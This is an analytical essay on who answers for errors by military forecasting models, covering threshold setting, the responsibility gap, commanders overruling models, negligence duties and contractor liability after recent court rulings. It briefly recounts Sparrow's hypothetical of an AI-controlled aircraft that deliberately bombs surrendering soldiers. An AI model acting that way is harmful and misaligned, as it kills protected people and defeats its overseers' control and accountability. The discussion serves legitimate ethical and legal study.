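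A good process should also lead to good results, and an organisation can check whether it does. American intelligence agencies rated analysts on how well they followed official standards. In 2011, Tetlock and Mellers urged the agencies to test their assumption that the analysts with the best ratings also made the most accurate forecasts. A brigade could make a similar check by comparing the losses of units that review routes thoroughly with those of units that review them carelessly, on trips with the same forecast risk. If the losses are the same, the reviews are probably a waste of time.

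### Blame for misses, then for false alarms

Outcome accountability works badly when overseers respond to one disaster at a time. Tetlock and Mellers use the term "accountability ping-pong" for the way blame swings between opposite errors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to connect the available clues. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, critics blamed the agencies for connecting too many.

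They argue that an agency under this kind of pressure mostly changes its threshold for giving a warning. Suppose attackers hit 100 out of 1,000 convoys in a year. With a high threshold, a model warns of 70 of those attacks and gives 180 false alarms. After a bad ambush, the brigade lowers the threshold, and the same model warns of 90 attacks but gives about 420 false alarms. When the escorts become exhausted and somebody complains about the waste, the brigade raises the threshold again. The model is still no better at distinguishing dangerous trips from safe ones. A better model might warn of 80 attacks with 150 false alarms, improving on the original in both respects, but the brigade has little time to build one while it is defending its last mistake.

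Tetlock and Mellers also expect the blame to make forecasts vaguer. An analyst who writes that an attack "cannot be excluded" is safe whatever happens. Levy told Furze that people who expect to be judged in hindsight also take fewer risks, which could be a problem if a commander becomes afraid to take a risk that the mission requires.

Tetlock and Mellers propose scoring numerical probabilities over many forecasts and keeping the choice of threshold separate. The analysts would answer for the 10% estimate, and whoever set 15% as the threshold for sending an escort would answer for that choice. Tetlock and Mellers admit that politicians may not want this responsibility. Few would openly accept any chance of missing an attack on a city, yet a policy of never missing one would mean accepting unlimited false alarms. A general's policy that no convoy may ever be lost has the same problem. Unless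 the general sets a threshold, a junior officer or a software engineer will choose one.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with certain machines, nobody can fairly be blamed, however good the records are. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and had a real choice.
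2. A machine's manual normally passes control from the maker to the user by stating what the machine will do. The user answers for a machine that works as described, and the maker answers for one that doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither has enough control, so it is unjust to blame either of them.

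The claim about prediction is weaker for most of the models described so far, because their weights stay fixed between updates. More importantly, people can control a risk without being able to predict each case. Matthias's own examples include a program that looks for lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Nobody can predict which healthy patient will get a false alarm, but the developers chose that balance of errors and can be asked to justify it.

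Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody knows the error rate, for example when the enemy has just changed its methods. Even then, somebody decided to use a model of unknown accuracy, and that person can answer for the decision.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe enemies and their families at least that much respect. In this case, he argues, no one can be. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they could not foresee what it would choose to do after learning from experience. The commanding officer did not control its choice. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using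 such a weapon would be unethical.

A route forecast is very different from a system that makes its own decisions, because a person still decides whether the convoy goes. But Sparrow says that responsibility can still be hard to assign when people rely on a machine's information. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot has two seconds to react, it seems unfair to blame the pilot. The convoy's commander had all morning to decide, so the objection is much weaker there.

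One reply is that commanders accept the risk knowingly. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target and answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for those that really choose their own targets. A forecasting model makes no choices, so his exception doesn't cover it. But the reply holds only if the commander knew the risk. If a briefer said there was "no danger", the commander didn't knowingly accept any risk, and responsibility moves to the briefer.

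Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility can be shared through the chain of command, which already divides it among people of different ranks. This fits the convoy well, since six parties each had a job. The danger is that each could blame the next. Sharing responsibility works only if the army assigns the jobs beforehand and keeps records that show who failed to do theirs.

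A third proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is for a person of sufficiently high standing to accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. A general might sign for every result of the route model, including its unforeseeable errors. The general's consent partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness. It would justify making the general explain the failure in public or resign, but would hardly justify prison for a mistake that nobody could have avoided. The general would also need the power to switch the model off, or the signature would be a formality.

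An army could compensate the families of people harmed by a model's errors without finding anyone at fault. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are no one's fault. The army could investigate the causes separately, and witnesses might speak more freely if payment didn't depend on proving that a colleague was negligent.

### Overruling the model

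Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of attack, the commander sends the convoy anyway, and attackers hit it. One attack can't show that the 60% forecast was correct, or that a 10% forecast would have been wrong, even though the commander seems to have ignored a correct forecast.

The inquiry should first find out what the commander disagreed with. Perhaps engineers had cleared the road an hour earlier, the model didn't yet have their report, and the commander put the risk at 15%. Or perhaps the commander accepted the 60% but knew that an outpost would run out of ammunition that night. If the expected loss was 6 soldiers on the road and 30 at the outpost, sending the convoy was reasonable, and the commander never overruled the forecast. A sentence the commander wrote before departure would be much better evidence of the reasoning than an explanation given afterwards.

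Officers have a strong incentive not to overrule a model, because they can blame the software if they follow a bad forecast but have no excuse if they reject a good one. If inquiries treat these two errors differently, officers will defer to the model even when they have information it didn't use. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they took an airliner for a fighter, although their ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing and sending a civilian code. In both kinds of case, a fair inquiry would ask what the officer knew and whether that was a good enough reason to follow or reject the model.

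An army can also score overrides as a group. Suppose that in 60 cases the model's average forecast of an attack was 50%, the commanders' average was 20%, and attackers hit 14 convoys, or 23%. The commanders were much closer, so the army should find out what they knew and add it to the model. This check works only when the convoy goes. If a commander cancels a trip that the model rated as safe, nobody learns whether attackers were waiting, though the unit that needed the supplies may suffer.

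### When a warning creates a duty

In 1932, an American court considered a similar problem after two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few owners supplied them at the time. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. When a forecast is cheap and reliable, there can therefore be a duty to obtain it as well as to heed it. Captain Ezekannagha raises the same issue for the military in asking whether a commander might be at fault for not using an available system.

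In a later case, Hand reduced negligence to a comparison. A person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an attack on the convoy would do 100 units of harm without an escort, and an escort would prevent 40 of them but have drawbacks equivalent to 2 units of harm. At a 10% risk of attack, the escort would prevent 4 units on average, twice the harm from its drawbacks. The brigade should therefore have sent one, and its threshold should have been 2/40, or 5%, rather than 15%. In that case, the fault lies with whoever set the threshold. Courts seldom apply such reasoning to combat decisions, but a military inquiry could.

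The calculation assumes that the 10% is reliable. A warning from a new model with no record creates at most a duty to investigate, perhaps by sending a drone along the road. The duty also depends on what the unit can do. A brigade with ten threatened convoys and four escorts can't protect them all, so its commander's duty is to choose sensibly and report the shortage. The same applies to the veterans' suicide-prevention programme, whose staff at first tried to contact fewer than half of the flagged patients. If a patient whom nobody called had died, it would matter whether a clinician had ignored the alert or managers had never provided enough staff.

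A strict duty to act on a model's forecasts could lead some staff to avoid running the model or saving its output, because any stored warning could later be used against them. To remove that incentive, an army would have to treat failure to use an approved model as seriously as failure to act on its forecast.

### What suppliers answer for

American soldiers generally can't sue the government over service-related injuries, so the convoy's survivors might sue the company that supplied the model. For decades, American courts strongly protected military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court barred claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

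In April 2026, the Court refused to extend that protection further. Winston Hencely, a soldier, was badly wounded in 2016 when an employee of the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Lower courts had blocked Hencely's suit because the military had command authority over the work (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The justices held, six to three, that the protection covers only contractor conduct that can count as the government's own. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government had required Fluor to hire Afghans but, on Hencely's account, had not required it to leave the bomber unsupervised (Good Morning America, 2026). The decision lets the suit continue but doesn't establish that Fluor was negligent.

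The reasoning in the case could apply to a forecasting model, although the case did not involve software. If the contract required the supplier to retrain the model every week and the supplier stopped for three months, the survivors could argue that the supplier had disobeyed the government. If the Army had ordered the supplier to leave out certain attack reports, the supplier would probably be protected.

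Many cases would be less clear. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* says that plaintiffs can now proceed by showing a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. Such a gap is hard to show when the government never said what it wanted, as when the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements. But vague requirements also weaken the supplier's defence under *Boyle*, because it had no precise specifications to follow. A contract that states the required accuracy, the conditions of use and the retraining schedule would make the position clearer for both sides.

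Congress could still change the rule to give contractors in combat zones more or less protection. One argument for more protection came from the three dissenting justices, who feared that suits against contractors would expose sensitive documents, take service members away from their duties and subject combat-zone decisions to scrutiny by judges and perhaps to state regulation.

Secrecy can also stop a valid claim. Hencely relied largely on the Army's own investigation of the bombing, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Without it, he would have had little evidence of what went wrong. By contrast, after three civilian engineers died in the 1948 crash of an American bomber, the Air Force refused to release the accident report to their families because the aircraft had carried secret equipment. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. The report, which relatives obtained decades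 later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

Even the government's investigators may lack the evidence to examine a forecasting model's error. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and updates it every month, the version that produced the 10% forecast may no longer exist when an inquiry begins. The saved forecast alone would show what the briefer received, but not whether the missing attack reports would have changed it. To test that, investigators need the old version and its inputs. If the system uses a language model, whose answers can vary at random, they also need to run it many times.

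Suppliers have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight tells contractors that it expects the Pentagon's new data platform to increase pressure on them to log and trace decisions made with AI. It advises them to settle data and software rights in a way that allows this while protecting the models. As a compromise, the supplier could keep every version used in operations for a fixed number of years and run it for investigators under supervision, without handing over the weights. The government would need to put this in the contract from the start, since buyers at FEMA found that they couldn't add testing requirements after the award.

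Another contract term affects who decides how a model is used. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. He also told it to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. Holland & Knight warns that this may conflict with commercial suppliers' safety limits, their acceptable-use policies and the usual ways of dividing risk.

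The argument for the term is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces fight. A commander also can't plan around a tool that its supplier might withdraw during an operation. But a use can be lawful and still unsuitable. Suppose a company built its model to predict traffic delays, and a brigade uses it to predict ambushes. No law forbids that, and under the new term the company might not be able to either. If the convoy is then ambushed, the company has a good argument that the brigade should answer for choosing the wrong tool.

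That argument would be much weaker if the company knew that the model failed on mountain roads and kept quiet. A supplier can permit any lawful use without promising that the model is accurate for every use, so it should still state in writing what it has tested. The *Boyle* rule gives it a financial reason to do so, because a supplier that hides a known danger loses the rule's protection. Once the supplier has warned the Army about mountain roads, the official who approves the model for them has to explain why.
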